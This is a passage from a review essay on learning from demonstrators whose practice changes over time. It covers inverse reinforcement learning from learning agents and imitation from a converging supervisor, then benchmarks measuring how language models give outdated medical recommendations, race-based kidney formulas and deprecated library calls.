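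In a small grid world, the learner's first policy scored −19.7 and its second scored 0.72. An observer with exact knowledge of both policies inferred a reward that led to the highest possible score, 5.68. Jacq and colleagues then tested the method on simulated robots, giving the observer only samples of behaviour. On a scale where the learner's first observed policy scores 0 and its last scores 1, the observer scored 1.54, 1.40 and 1.53 on three tasks, but −0.99 on a fourth, which used a hopping robot. The researchers suspect that the robot's frequent early falls led the method to infer a reward for lying on the ground.

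The successful observers started from a copy of the learner's last behaviour and then practised in the simulator for about two million steps. A hospital can't let a model practise on patients, so an inferred reward would be harder to use there.

Jacq and colleagues' method also assumes that the learner keeps improving. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, object that people make mistakes as they learn and sometimes get worse. They assume instead that the learner adjusts its policy parameters θ in the direction that locally raises its expected reward fastest. This allows for changes that make performance worse, because a step in that direction can overshoot.

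In their model, the reward is a weighted sum of features with weights ω. Each step is then a linear function of ω, and the observer can estimate the weights by least squares, minimising

Σ_t ‖θ_{t+1} − θ_t − η_t G_t ω‖²

Here η_t is the step size, and G_t describes how a small change in each parameter would affect the expected total of each feature. The observer picks the weights whose predicted steps come closest to the actual ones. When it sees only behaviour, it must first estimate the parameters and step sizes.

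In a grid world, this method recovered the reward from four kinds of learner, including three that didn't follow the rule it assumed. It also found a good reward for the hopping robot, where Jacq and colleagues' method failed again. But it had the advantage of hand-chosen reward features, such as the distance the robot had moved, while theirs had to learn its reward with a neural network.

### When a change is not an improvement

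Ramponi and colleagues allow for occasional setbacks, but their learner still moves towards a fixed reward on average. Hüyük and colleagues tested a more serious failure with a "regressing" doctor, who gradually learned the true weights during the first half of the record, then gradually lost all of that knowledge. The model of a learning doctor estimated the true weights with an error of 0.246, hardly better than the 0.251 from assuming that the doctor never changed. For a doctor who learned by Bayes' rule, the errors were 0.149 and 0.224, respectively. Describing a change doesn't require knowing whether it was good, so the smooth version still tracked the regressing doctor's beliefs fairly well.

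Ranking demonstrations by date did much worse. Hüyük and colleagues adapted T-REX, which learns a reward from ranked examples, by ranking later decisions above earlier ones. Its error in estimating the true weights was above 1.4 for every simulated doctor, while giving all features equal weight had an error of 0.477. Even when doctors are improving, later patients may be sicker, so later decisions don't always have better results. Ramponi and colleagues also used T-REX with behaviour ranked by date, and it found a good reward for the hopping robot but not for a robot arm reaching for a target.

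Real practice can also move in the wrong direction for years, as it did with tight glucose control. Someone who watched hospitals adopt it might have inferred that even tighter control was better. In the liver records, the importance of INR rose, fell and rose again, so the direction an observer infers depends on when they look. Attempts to extrapolate moral change face the same problem and are covered in a later section.

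*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) uses weaker assumptions and studies a "no-regret" learner, whose average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero over time. The paper proves that an observer can find the best action but that no method is guaranteed to recover the whole reward, because once the learner settles on the best action, its behaviour no longer shows how much worse the others are. The observer can achieve the guarantee for the best action just by copying the learner's previous choice, so it does not need to extrapolate in this general case.

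The observer can recover more from a learner who follows a soft choice rule and whose estimates converge on the true rewards. Such a learner still chooses weaker options occasionally, and the observer can infer the options' relative values from how often each is chosen. A demonstrator who makes some mistakes can therefore be more informative than one who makes none. However, both results assume that the learner eventually learns which option is best, and this assumption failed in the case of tight glucose control.

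Another option is to avoid ranking the demonstrators. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which someone sets an upper limit on how far each demonstrator could fall short of the best possible result. The method then keeps every reward that is consistent with all of these limits, so adding demonstrators can only narrow the set. Kim and colleagues prove that enough varied demonstrators can identify the right rewards even if none of them is close to optimal. They also construct cases where the error of a ranking-based method remains substantial.

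This method could suit records from several eras, because a hospital could set a limit for each without claiming that every era was better than the last. But if a limit is too low, the method rules out the true reward. Someone who trusted tight glucose control in 2008 would probably have set its limit too low.

### Imitating a supervisor who is still learning

A model can also imitate a demonstrator who is still improving. In this setting, the model acts, a supervisor says what it should have done in each situation it reached, and the model learns from the corrections. A surgeon who is new to a robot's controls might give worse corrections in the first week than in the tenth. In *On-Policy Robot Imitation Learning from a Converging Supervisor*, Balakrishna, Thananjeyan and colleagues (2019) asked whether a model that learns from all the corrections can still match the final supervisor.

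They measure this by regret, which is the model's total error minus that of the best single policy in hindsight. Their result compares regret against the final supervisor with regret against the supervisors who actually gave the corrections:

Regret(final) ≤ Regret(actual) + 4δ · Σ_i d_i

Here d_i is the average distance between the actions the supervisor recommended in round i and those the final supervisor would have recommended. The constant δ is the largest possible distance between two actions. Old corrections therefore do harm only insofar as they differ from the final ones. If d_i starts at 1 and halves every round, the sum never reaches 2, so its effect on the average round shrinks towards zero as rounds are added.

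A late, sudden change weakens the guarantee more. Suppose the ten-year hospital from the first section used this method with one round per year, and the old and new treatments are a distance of 1 apart. The seven old years add 7 to the sum, or 0.7 per year. That average falls to 0.1 only after 70 years, if practice never changes again. The guarantee holds in the long run but gives little protection soon after a change.

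The theorem also depends on conditions that historical records don't meet. The supervisor has to be available to correct the model in whatever situations it reaches, and the proof needs mathematical assumptions about the model's error function. Most importantly, the theorem requires the supervisor's corrections to settle, but not to improve. Balakrishna and colleagues acknowledge that they implicitly assume the corrections get better. A supervisor who gradually settled on a harmful practice would still meet the theorem's requirement, and the model would learn that practice.

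In the experiments, the supervisor was a planning program that improved as it gathered data. The imitator closely matched the program on simulated reaching and pushing tasks and learned to follow it on a surgical robot. The main practical benefit was speed, as the imitator ran up to 80 times faster than the planning program in simulation. These tests support the idea that an imitator can keep up with a changing supervisor, but none involved a person whose skill was improving.

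### Students whose aims change

Apprenticeship learning infers a demonstrator's aim and then finds a policy for achieving it. In *Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations with Evolving Rewards*, Islam, Debnath and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that the aim stays fixed. They studied 244 undergraduates who used a probability tutoring program in five semesters between spring 2021 and spring 2025. For each of ten problems, students chose whether to solve it alone, work through it with the program or read a worked example. The researchers trained their model on data from earlier semesters and used it to predict students' choices in a later one.

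The model, called HALIDE, divides each student's work into stretches with a similar pattern of behaviour, then groups the stretches into strategies. A student might rely on worked examples at first and solve problems alone later, and the model can give those two stretches different aims. It also gives more weight to students who learned more, as measured by

gain = (post-test − pre-test) / √(1 − pre-test)

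with both scores on a scale from 0 to 1. After standardising the gains, the researchers converted them into weights between 0 and 1, so a student with an average gain got a weight of 0.5. They also classed 94 students as strong demonstrators because they had moved into a higher performance group or stayed in the top one.

| Training data | Weighted by gain | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Strong students only | No | 0.803 |
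| Strong students only | Yes | 0.813 |
| All students | No | 0.769 |
| All students | Yes | 0.827 |

Adding the weaker students made predictions worse when all students were weighted equally but better when the weights reflected learning. This suggests that a developer can keep imperfect demonstrations, whereas the Stanford group discarded them by training only on the patients of low-mortality doctors. The evidence is not strong, because the results varied a lot between the four test semesters and a statistical test couldn't distinguish HALIDE from several of the alternatives. Adding the same weights to a simpler model that assumes one fixed aim made almost no difference.

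In this study, each student's aims change as they learn over a single course, and students in every semester followed the same procedure. The study is therefore more a test of changing demonstrators than of changing eras. The score measures how well the model predicts students' choices, and the researchers haven't yet tested whether a tutor that follows the model's suggestions would help anyone learn.

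Weighting by results avoids assuming that later is better, but it requires a measure of success for each demonstrator. Test scores provide one here. For liver transplants, the obvious measure is survival, but Hüyük and colleagues left it out because they would have had to make strong assumptions about how each death or recovery changed doctors' beliefs.

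## Medical answers that later evidence or guidelines replaced

Language models learn medicine mostly from text, and superseded recommendations stay in articles, textbooks and websites long after doctors stop following them. Medical organisations date both their recommendations and the replacements, so researchers can check which version a model's answer matches. They have done this with two sets of test questions, and the results seem to disagree. On one set, models match the old answers about as well as the current ones, but on the other they choose the current answer several times as often as the old one.

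### Reviews that changed their verdict

The Cochrane Collaboration publishes systematic reviews, which weigh together the studies on a medical question, and updates many of them as new evidence appears. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) collected the abstracts of 16,501 reviews published between 2000 and January 2024. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, to turn each review's objective into a question and label its conclusion as supported, refuted or not enough information. The resulting dataset, MedRevQA, contains 1,535 questions with two or more reviews, and the verdict changed on 512 of them. Those 512 questions make up MedChangeQA, and two annotators, one of them a physician, checked all of its labels by hand.

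One question is whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeated urinary tract infections in children. In 2011, reviewers concluded that large, better-designed trials were needed, so the old label is "not enough information". In 2019, they concluded that antibiotics may reduce the risk, though the benefit may be small, so the new label is "supported". A model that answers "not enough information" gives the outdated answer.

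The most common change in the set is from "not enough information" to a definite label. The number of claims labeled "not enough information" fell from 237 to 160, while "supported" rose from 152 to 221 and "refuted" from 123 to 131. An outdated answer is therefore often just too cautious, and doesn't necessarily recommend something doctors have abandoned.

Vladika and colleagues asked eight models the questions without supporting documents, then scored the answers against both sets of labels. In the table, recall is the percentage of questions with each label that the model labelled correctly, averaged over the three labels. F1 combines recall with precision. The last column gives the percentage of answers that matched the old label.

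| Model | F1, old labels | F1, new labels | Recall, old labels | Recall, new labels | Outdated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.1 | 31.1 | 38.9 | 34.5 | 39.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 33.9 | 33.7 | 37.6 | 35.5 | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 | 34.1 | 36.6 | 39.3 | 32.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.8 | 26.0 | 37.1 | 30.8 | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.9 | 32.2 | 38.6 | 35.1 | 40.6% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 29.3 | 33.2 | 35.3 | 35.7 | 32.0% |
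| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 35.9 | 33.1 | 39.8 | 34.3 | 37.3% |
| BioMistral 7B | 36.3 | 35.3 | 37.2 | 35.5 | 37.1% |

A model that picked one of the three labels at random would match the old label a third of the time. With 512 questions, its score would usually fall between 29% and 37%. The outdated shares range from 32% to 41%, and only those of GPT-4o, Mistral and DeepSeek are clearly above what chance would produce.

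Even their scores could come from a cautious tendency to answer "not enough information". A model that always gave that answer would match 46% of the old labels and 31% of the new ones. A model that ignored the questions and answered "not enough information" 60% of the time, "supported" 30% of the time and "refuted" 10% of the time would have an outdated share of 39%, about the same as GPT-4o's.

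The instructions may have encouraged such caution. The researchers told GPT-4o-mini to label a conclusion "supported" or "refuted" even if the reviewers had low certainty in it, but gave the tested models no such instruction. A model that knew the 2019 antibiotics review could therefore reasonably have answered "not enough information".

Recall is a fairer measure because a model that ignores the questions scores a third on average, however cautious its answers are. The eight models average 37.6% against the old labels and 35.1% against the new, and six of them score higher on the old. This suggests a slight lean towards older verdicts, but it is clearer that the models did little better on either set than if they had ignored the questions.

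The models' explanations are better evidence of outdated memory. One question asks whether probiotics reduce the risk of a serious bowel disease in very premature babies. A 2014 review found that they do and recommended a change in practice, but its 2023 update called for more large, high-quality trials. Mistral answered "supported" and cited the 2014 review. Vladika and colleagues read many of the wrong answers and report that outdated references were the most common cause, though they did not publish a count.

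### Older reviews in the training text

One possible reason a model would recall the 2014 review better than its update is that older reviews have had more time to spread across the web. Vladika and colleagues could test this for OLMo 2 because its developers published its training text, a corpus of about three trillion tokens (words or parts of words) called Dolma. The journal's name, *Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews*, appears there 144,493 times. The researchers searched the corpus for the title of every review in MedRevQA and found that the average number of appearances fell almost steadily from older to newer reviews.

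This fits the mixture formula, in which an era with more examples gets more weight. But a title count measures how often people mention a review, and some mentions may come from articles that call it out of date. Cochrane updates also often keep the title of the version they replace, so the two are hard to count separately.

OLMo's answers don't support the explanation either. Older reviews are more common in its training text, but on this test it had the lowest outdated share of the eight models, and its recall was almost the same for old and new labels.

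### Questions from successive guidelines

The second test uses clinical guidelines, which professional societies issue to advise doctors. For *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched a public archive of medical papers and built 3,411 chains of guidelines, each containing successive versions from one organisation on one topic. A language model compared the latest version in a chain with earlier ones and extracted recommendations that had changed, and a second model checked that both versions addressed the same decision. The resulting 721 multiple-choice questions make up TempoMed-Bench.

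Each question has five options: the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible alternatives that neither guideline recommends, and "I don't know". One question describes a 45-year-old Korean woman with a body mass index of 24.2, a large waist, signs of diabetes and a fatty liver, and asks for her diagnosis under the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity's 2024 guideline. Under that guideline, doctors can confirm excess fat from the waist measurement, so she has clinical obesity. The 2022 version used only body mass index, with a threshold of 25, so she would not have been considered obese.

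| Model | Current | Outdated | Two distractors combined | Don't know or unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 11.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 45.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.6% | 23.8% | 16.1% | 0.5% |

This is stronger evidence than the shares of outdated answers on MedChangeQA because each question also offers two distractors. A model that guessed would pick the outdated recommendation in about a third of its wrong answers, but GPT-5 picked it in 84% of them.

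Memory of the old guideline may not explain the whole gap. The outdated option was once real advice, while a language model invented the distractors, and some are easy to rule out. In the obesity question, one distractor is to ignore the patient's body mass index and other illnesses. In a question about safety checklists for radiotherapy, another is a fully automated system with no human checks or risk analysis.

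The order of the options could also affect the results, because the question-writing instructions always made the current answer option A and the outdated one option B. Guan and colleagues also tested two rearranged versions of each question, but a tendency to choose early options could still raise both scores, especially for small models.

Models were less accurate on guidelines whose current versions were more recent. The decline was gradual, with no sharp drop at the model's training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer recommendations appear less often in training text, and Vladika and colleagues explain their own results the same way. The decline may also be gradual because guidelines usually follow trials that researchers have already published and discussed, so a model can learn the reasons for a new recommendation before a society adopts it.

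### Why the two tests disagree

On MedChangeQA, 39.4% of GPT-4o's answers matched the old label. On TempoMed-Bench, it chose the current recommendation six times as often as the outdated one, although it often answered "I don't know". Since the same model produced both results, the contrast must come largely from the tests rather than the choice of models.

MedChangeQA requires a verdict on the strength of the evidence, which depends partly on how much evidence a model treats as sufficient. TempoMed-Bench supplies the current recommendation, so a model only has to recognise it. The same model might not recall the recommendation unaided, because models often fail to recall facts they have stored, as the comparison of stored and usable facts in the first section showed.

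The tests suggest that models from 2024 and 2025 mostly recognised current medical answers but sometimes chose outdated ones. TempoMed-Bench is better evidence for this because its wrong options separate outdated answers from other errors. However, its scores probably overstate how often models give current advice in conversation, where they have no list of options to choose from.

A model can also accept an old recommendation when someone proposes it. *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on patient scenarios based on 195 recommendations from HIV and diabetes guidelines. GPT-4o endorsed current advice 90% of the time but rejected outdated advice only 39.5% of the time. The researchers wrote the outdated versions themselves, so GPT-4o was probably not recalling an earlier guideline when it accepted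 them. A doctor who asks whether to continue an old treatment might therefore get a yes from a model that would choose the current treatment from a list.

### Asking about an earlier year

People sometimes need the old answer, for example to judge whether a doctor's decision was reasonable at the time. Guan and colleagues changed the year in each question to the year of the earlier guideline, which made the outdated option correct. Accuracy on these historical questions was 25–54% of the accuracy on the current questions.

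The year had some effect on the answers. With unusable and "don't know" answers excluded, GPT-5 chose the old recommendation about 17% of the time when the question named the latest guideline and 38% when it named the earlier one. For GPT-4.1, the figures were about 19% and 27%. Both shifts were in the right direction, but neither model usually chose the old recommendation even when the question named the earlier guideline.

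In another test, the researchers asked a model whether it agreed with a recommendation under the most recent guideline "on or before" a given year. They asked this for every year from 2000 to 2026, about both the old recommendation and the new one. Correct answers would switch from the old to the new in the year of the update. GPT-5's answers did so in only 2 of 55 cases (3.6%), and in 78% of cases they formed no consistent pattern.

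The test is strict, though. Each case needs 54 yes-or-no answers. If one wrong answer breaks the pattern, a model that gets each answer right 98% of the time would produce an unbroken pattern in only about a third of cases.

The expected answers for the earliest years are also questionable. To be marked correct, a model had to agree with the old recommendation for every year before the update, even years before the earlier guideline existed. One example asks about a Chinese expert group's lung screening advice as of 2000. If the group had published nothing by then, "no" would be a sensible answer, but it would count against the model. GPT-5 probably is poor at identifying when guidelines changed, but the 78% figure may overstate the problem.

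### Race-based formulas for kidney and lung function

A superseded formula can be more direct evidence of old knowledge, because its constants are recognisable. Doctors use age, sex and blood creatinine to estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood. A widely used 2009 equation also multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black, which made the kidneys look healthier. The multiplier raised an estimate of 55 to 64, and an estimate below 60 is a common sign of kidney disease.

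In 2021, a race-free equation for estimating kidney function replaced the earlier one that included race, and the American Society of Nephrology and the National Kidney Foundation have recommended removing race from the calculation. *A Health System Framework for Addressing Structural Racism* reports that when the hospital group Mass General Brigham adopted a race-free calculation, one in three of its Black patients moved to a different category.

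Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, asked four chatbots nine questions, five times each. When asked how to calculate kidney function, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes recommended using race, even when the question didn't mention race. Some answers included false claims about muscle mass as justification. When asked about lung capacity, all four chatbots gave race-based answers if the question mentioned a Black patient, but none did if it didn't mention race.

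The researchers ran each question five times, which helped because some of the problematic answers appeared in only some runs. We would expect this from a model that has learned both older and newer practices and samples between them. The lung questions also suggest that the word "Black" can point the model to an older era, because the older formulas are the ones that use race. The researchers suggest older and biased training text as a cause, but they couldn't check because the developers didn't disclose the text.

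Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, measured the race adjustment without asking about formulas. They invented 20,000 patients with random ages, sexes, races and creatinine levels, then asked three models to estimate each patient's kidney function. They fitted the answers to the form of the 2009 equation:

eGFR = μ · min(Scr/α, 1)^β₁ · max(Scr/α, 1)^β₂ · γ^age · δ [if female] · ε [if Black]

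Here eGFR is the estimated filtration rate, Scr is the creatinine level and α is a reference level that depends on sex. The other Greek letters are constants to estimate, including the race multiplier ε. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so ordinary linear regression can estimate the constants.

| Source | Race multiplier ε |
|---|---|
| 2009 equation | 1.159 |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 |
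| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 |

GPT-4's multiplier is almost exactly that of the abandoned equation, so the model very likely learned it from old text. Claude's is larger and closer to the 1.212 in MDRD, a still older formula. But Gemini's is close to 1, even though Google presumably trained it on much of the same medical literature, so old text doesn't have to determine a model's answers. The difference might come from later training on human ratings, which Omiye and colleagues suggest had already corrected some answers about race.

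Every prompt stated the patient's race, which may have led the models to treat it as relevant. The three models also date from 2023 and 2024, so their multipliers don't show whether current models have the same problem.

### Giving the model the current guidance

If models have learned the current recommendation but still give an older one, including the current one in the prompt should help. Vladika and colleagues added the abstract of the top search result to each question in MedChangeQA. This raised the F1 scores of five models by 3–16 points, but none scored above 43.

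Guan and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 two sets of biomedical search tools, ToolUniverse and Biomni, and the results were mixed. The accuracies from this test appear to leave out unusable and "don't know" answers, so they are higher than those in the earlier table.

| Model and tools | Current guidelines | Historical guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 78.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 with ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
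| GPT-4.1 with Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 alone | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 with ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5 with Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |

Search helped more with historical questions, where the models had more room to improve. In one failure the researchers examined, the model found the right guideline but still answered incorrectly. A web search had also returned other documents on the topic, and the researchers blame the error on conflicts among the documents.

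Search can also return the superseded version. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites an experiment by Ahmed and colleagues in which outdated documents led a model to abandon correct answers. Larger models did better if the prompt stated when the old evidence stopped applying. Wu and colleagues found that two small models became worse at rejecting outdated advice after retrieval. Fine-tuning on pairs of current and outdated advice, combined with retrieval, gave the best overall results for every model they trained.

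In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 newer models on 1,709 changed recommendations from the guideline chains that Guan and colleagues had built. They gave each model the earlier recommendation and passages from the new guideline, so it didn't have to find the right document, and asked for an updated recommendation. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the 14, reflected the change in 98.0% of cases, gave a clinically correct answer in 91.6%, and included every important part of the change in 77.9%.

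Most of the incomplete answers seem to have problems other than outdated advice. Zeng and colleagues analyzed the errors of a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B. It fully incorporated 58.5% of the changes, and 5.9% of its answers kept outdated advice. Common errors included leaving out a condition or misstating how strong or certain a recommendation was. Telling the model to put the new guideline first reduced the share of answers that kept outdated advice to 4.3%, but had no clear effect on how many changes it fully incorporated.

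Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in 10.7% of cases where a guideline changed a recommendation's strength or certainty, compared with 3.0% of cases where it added a recommendation. Changes in strength or certainty are a plausible weak point for any model, because most of the old wording is still correct afterward.

### Answer keys that go out of date

An old test can also make newer models appear to do well. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) checked MedGUIDE, a 2025 benchmark built from US cancer guidelines. Only 43.8% of its questions on the most common type of lung cancer still matched the current guideline, compared with 92.2% of those on liver cancer. The lung cancer guideline changes four to six times a year, and the liver cancer guideline changes one to three times.

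The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B on recent guideline changes. The best version's accuracy for this type of lung cancer rose from 44.8% to 58.4% on a newer test of cancer staging, but its score on MedGUIDE's lung cancer questions fell from 32.7% to 23.2%. A developer who relied on MedGUIDE, the older benchmark, would have concluded that the update made the model worse.

Scores against the same answer key give a minimum estimate of how often stronger models choose outdated answers. GPT-5.4 matched the key on 82.1% of the lung cancer questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 85.1%. Only 43.8% of the key's answers are still current. Even if the models matched all of those, they must also have chosen the outdated answer on at least 68% and 73%, respectively, of the questions where the guideline had changed.

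These figures are much higher than GPT-5's 15% on TempoMed-Bench, but they don't show that newer models favor outdated recommendations. MedGUIDE's answers come from the old guideline, so the current recommendation may not be among the options, and the old one may be the best choice available. The models could also have seen the benchmark during training.

On Huang and colleagues' staging test, which has a current answer key, GPT-5.4 scored 65.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 65.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 67.3%. Outdated rules can explain few of the errors, because using an earlier rule would change the correct stage in only 2.5% of cases.

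## Deprecated library functions in generated code

Unlike a replaced medical guideline, which is out of date for every new patient, an old library function may still be the right choice, because a program can only call functions that exist in the version of the library it runs with. Many projects stay on an old version for years, since upgrading can break working code. Generated code can therefore use an old function in a project that has upgraded, or a new one in a project that has not.

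A library is a collection of functions that programmers reuse instead of writing their own. Its maintainers usually replace a function in stages. They add the new function, leave the old one working, and mark the old one as deprecated, which means they advise users to stop calling it. Programs that call it still run but may show a warning. In a later version the maintainers delete the old function, and programs that still call it fail. SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, replaced a function that counts combinations:

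```python
# Before
from scipy.misc import comb
comb(5, 2)

# After
from scipy.special import comb
comb(5, 2)
```

Both versions count the ways to choose two items from five. The call itself is identical, and only the function's location has changed.

Calls to a library function stay in public code long after the library deprecates it. Wang and colleagues (2024) cite earlier research in which programmers eventually upgraded only 22% of outdated calls.

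### The influence of the surrounding code

Wang and colleagues paired old functions with their replacements by reading the documentation and change logs of eight Python libraries, covering versions released since January 2019. They found 247 pairs and kept the 145 for which public code contained both functions. They measured how often each model chose the old function, out of the cases where it chose either one. This rate ranged from 25% to 38% across the seven models, and larger models generally had higher rates. In the CodeGen family, the smallest model chose the old function 24.9% of the time and the largest 34.2%.

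These overall rates would have been higher if a larger share of the test programs had come from old code, where the original programmer had used the old function. About a third did (9,022 of 28,125). Models chose the old function far more often after old code than after new code (see the first section).

The mix also explains most of the effect of model size. Calculating from the published rates, about nine-tenths of the rise within the CodeGen family came from programs that already used old code. When the program used new code, the rate rose only from 9.0% to 11.1%. The larger models seem mainly to have been better at continuing a program in its existing style.

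The surrounding code gives a model many clues about whether it is written in the old or new style. For a typical pair of functions, programs using the old one and programs using the new one shared only about 27% of their variable and function names. Wang and colleagues also calculated the probability that six of the models assigned to each function's name. On average, the name that matched the preceding code, old or new, was more probable.

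The clues are weaker when a replacement works much like the original. In 2021 PyTorch moved many linear algebra functions to a new location. Models chose the old function in roughly 50–70% of cases for PyTorch, compared with under 20% for NumPy. These rates aren't directly comparable, because 42% of the PyTorch test programs were old, compared with 16% for NumPy.

### Replacing the call and supplying documentation

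Wang and colleagues tried two repairs on cases where a model had used an old function but the original programmer had used the new one. Both need a list of old functions and their replacements so that software can recognise an old name in the model's output. One repair deletes the old name and everything after it, inserts the new name, and lets the model finish the line. The other adds a comment telling the model to use the new function and has the model write the line again.

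| Model | Name inserted: uses new function | Name inserted: line matches original | Comment added: uses new function | Comment added: line matches original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 350M | 92.1% | 30.8% | 25.7% | 8.9% |
| CodeGen 6B | 85.2% | 43.5% | 77.4% | 35.3% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 99.5% | 48.1% | 95.5% | 43.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | – | – | 97.2% | 20.5% |

Inserting the name was more reliable, but it requires control over how the model generates text, which GPT-3.5's users don't have. Fewer than half of the repaired lines matched the original. Some of the others may have worked, since there is often more than one way to write a call, but some did not. After the software inserted `tf.saved_model.load`, one model continued as if the name were unfinished and wrote `tf.saved_model.load_meta_graph_def()`, which is invalid.

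Both repairs cover only the changes on the list, so someone has to keep it current. The software also has to check which version of the library a project uses, or it will insert new functions into programs that can't run them.

Documentation gives a model more information than a new name does. Ashik and colleagues tested 45 deprecated functions, 128 modified functions and 97 new ones. They asked 11 models to write a short example of each change, then ran the examples with the library version that introduced it. Given documentation, the models used the recommended replacement for a deprecated function in about 95% of examples. When the prompt also told them to reason step by step and check their work, they used it in all but 3 of 495 attempts. The most striking result was for CodeLlama 13B, which used the replacement in 16% of examples with only a short description of the change, in 89% with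 documentation, and in all 45 with both documentation and the extra instructions.

When given documentation for deprecated functions, even small models from 2023 and 2024 nearly always chose the right replacement. Calling it correctly was harder, and only about 77% of the examples that used the replacement ran. Across all three kinds of change, the instructions to reason and check raised the share of examples that ran from 66% to about 74%.

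Modified functions were the hardest. With documentation, the models' code reflected the change in 87% of examples, and 58% of those ran. Even with the extra instructions, a common failure was using the right function without accounting for the change to its arguments (the values a program passes to it). The medical model in the previous section had a similar weakness with changes to a recommendation's strength or certainty.

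A model can ignore a library update and still write working code. Ashik and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to demonstrate `numpy.unique_values`, which NumPy introduced in 2024. The model instead called the older `np.unique` and used `unique_values` as a variable name. This counts as a failure because the request was for the new function, but the older function still works.

### Asking for a particular version

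Naming an old library version in the prompt may not be enough to get code that works with it. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, with about 124,000 questions. The versions were those that appeared most often in the requirements files of public projects, and some were several years old. For each version, the researchers recorded which functions existed and what arguments they took, so they could separate functions that had stayed the same from those that maintainers had added, removed or modified.

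In one task, models filled in a missing call in a real program. Giving them a description of the function, with its name removed, raised accuracy by 10–20 percentage points. Adding the library version to the description did not consistently improve accuracy. On PyTorch functions that had changed between versions, GPT-5.5's accuracy went from 89.0% to 90.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 77.2% to 77.1%.

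Cipollone and colleagues conclude that most current models are "version-oblivious". Accuracy was about the same with and without the version number in the prompt, but this is weaker evidence for their conclusion than it seems, because there were few version errors to correct. When the prompt named the version, models usually chose a function from another version in only about 1% of cases or fewer. Most wrong answers were either real functions from the right version that did something else, or functions that had never existed. Given the similar accuracy, version errors were probably rare without the version number too.

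A second task tested knowledge of versions more directly. The prompt named a function and a version, and the model had to list the function's arguments from memory. The table shows F1 scores for PyTorch, and the last column gives the share of listed arguments that belonged to a different version of the same function.

| Model | Unchanged functions | Changed functions | Arguments from another version |
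|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.7 | 86.1 | 6.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.8 | 84.4 | 6.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.2 | 76.1 | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.9 | 63.0 | 12.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86.8 | 62.2 | 11.5% |

The models made these mistakes even though every question named the version. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, made about half as many as GPT-4.1, but all five models still did noticeably worse on changed functions.

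An argument from another version could come from an earlier or a later one, so the last column doesn't show that models prefer old code. The variation in scores across releases is better evidence. Scores for changed functions fell towards the most recent versions, while scores for unchanged functions stayed nearly flat. The mixture formula predicts this pattern if recent versions appear in less of the training text. Closeness to the models' training cutoffs did not explain the decline. Letting three of the models reason before answering raised their scores, but the gap between changed and unchanged functions still widened at the same rate.

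Cipollone and colleagues tested models without tools, whereas a coding agent can look up documentation and run its code. They argue that memory still matters because an agent only looks something up when it recognises that it might be wrong. If a function has been deleted, calling it causes an error that the agent can see and correct, but an old function that still works may cause no error. The next section covers Go conventions that are outdated but still work.

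Real projects also combine many libraries, each with its own version. In *Environment-Aware Code Generation*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models programming tasks with the exact version of every library involved, then ran the resulting code with those versions. The tasks covered 36 Python libraries and 202 versions. In some tasks the model had to write new code, and in others it had to convert a working program from one set of versions to another.

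| Model | New code | Conversion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 27.8% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23.9% | 66.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 18.5% | 57.2% |

The table gives the share of first attempts that passed all the tests. Wu and colleagues point out that models do much better on standard programming benchmarks (DeepSeek-V3 scores 88.4% on one). But those benchmarks use different, often simpler tasks, so the gap can't be attributed to the version requirements alone. Running the same tasks without a version requirement would help measure how much difficulty it adds.

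A smaller test, on 82 tasks, counted deprecated functions directly. Llama 3.1 8B produced 53 working conversions, 18 of which used a deprecated function, as did 7 of its 25 working programs for new code. Adding retrieved documentation reduced the count to 3 of 23 for new code but made no real difference to conversions (19 of 55). This might be because a conversion prompt already contains a program written for other versions, and the model follows its style.

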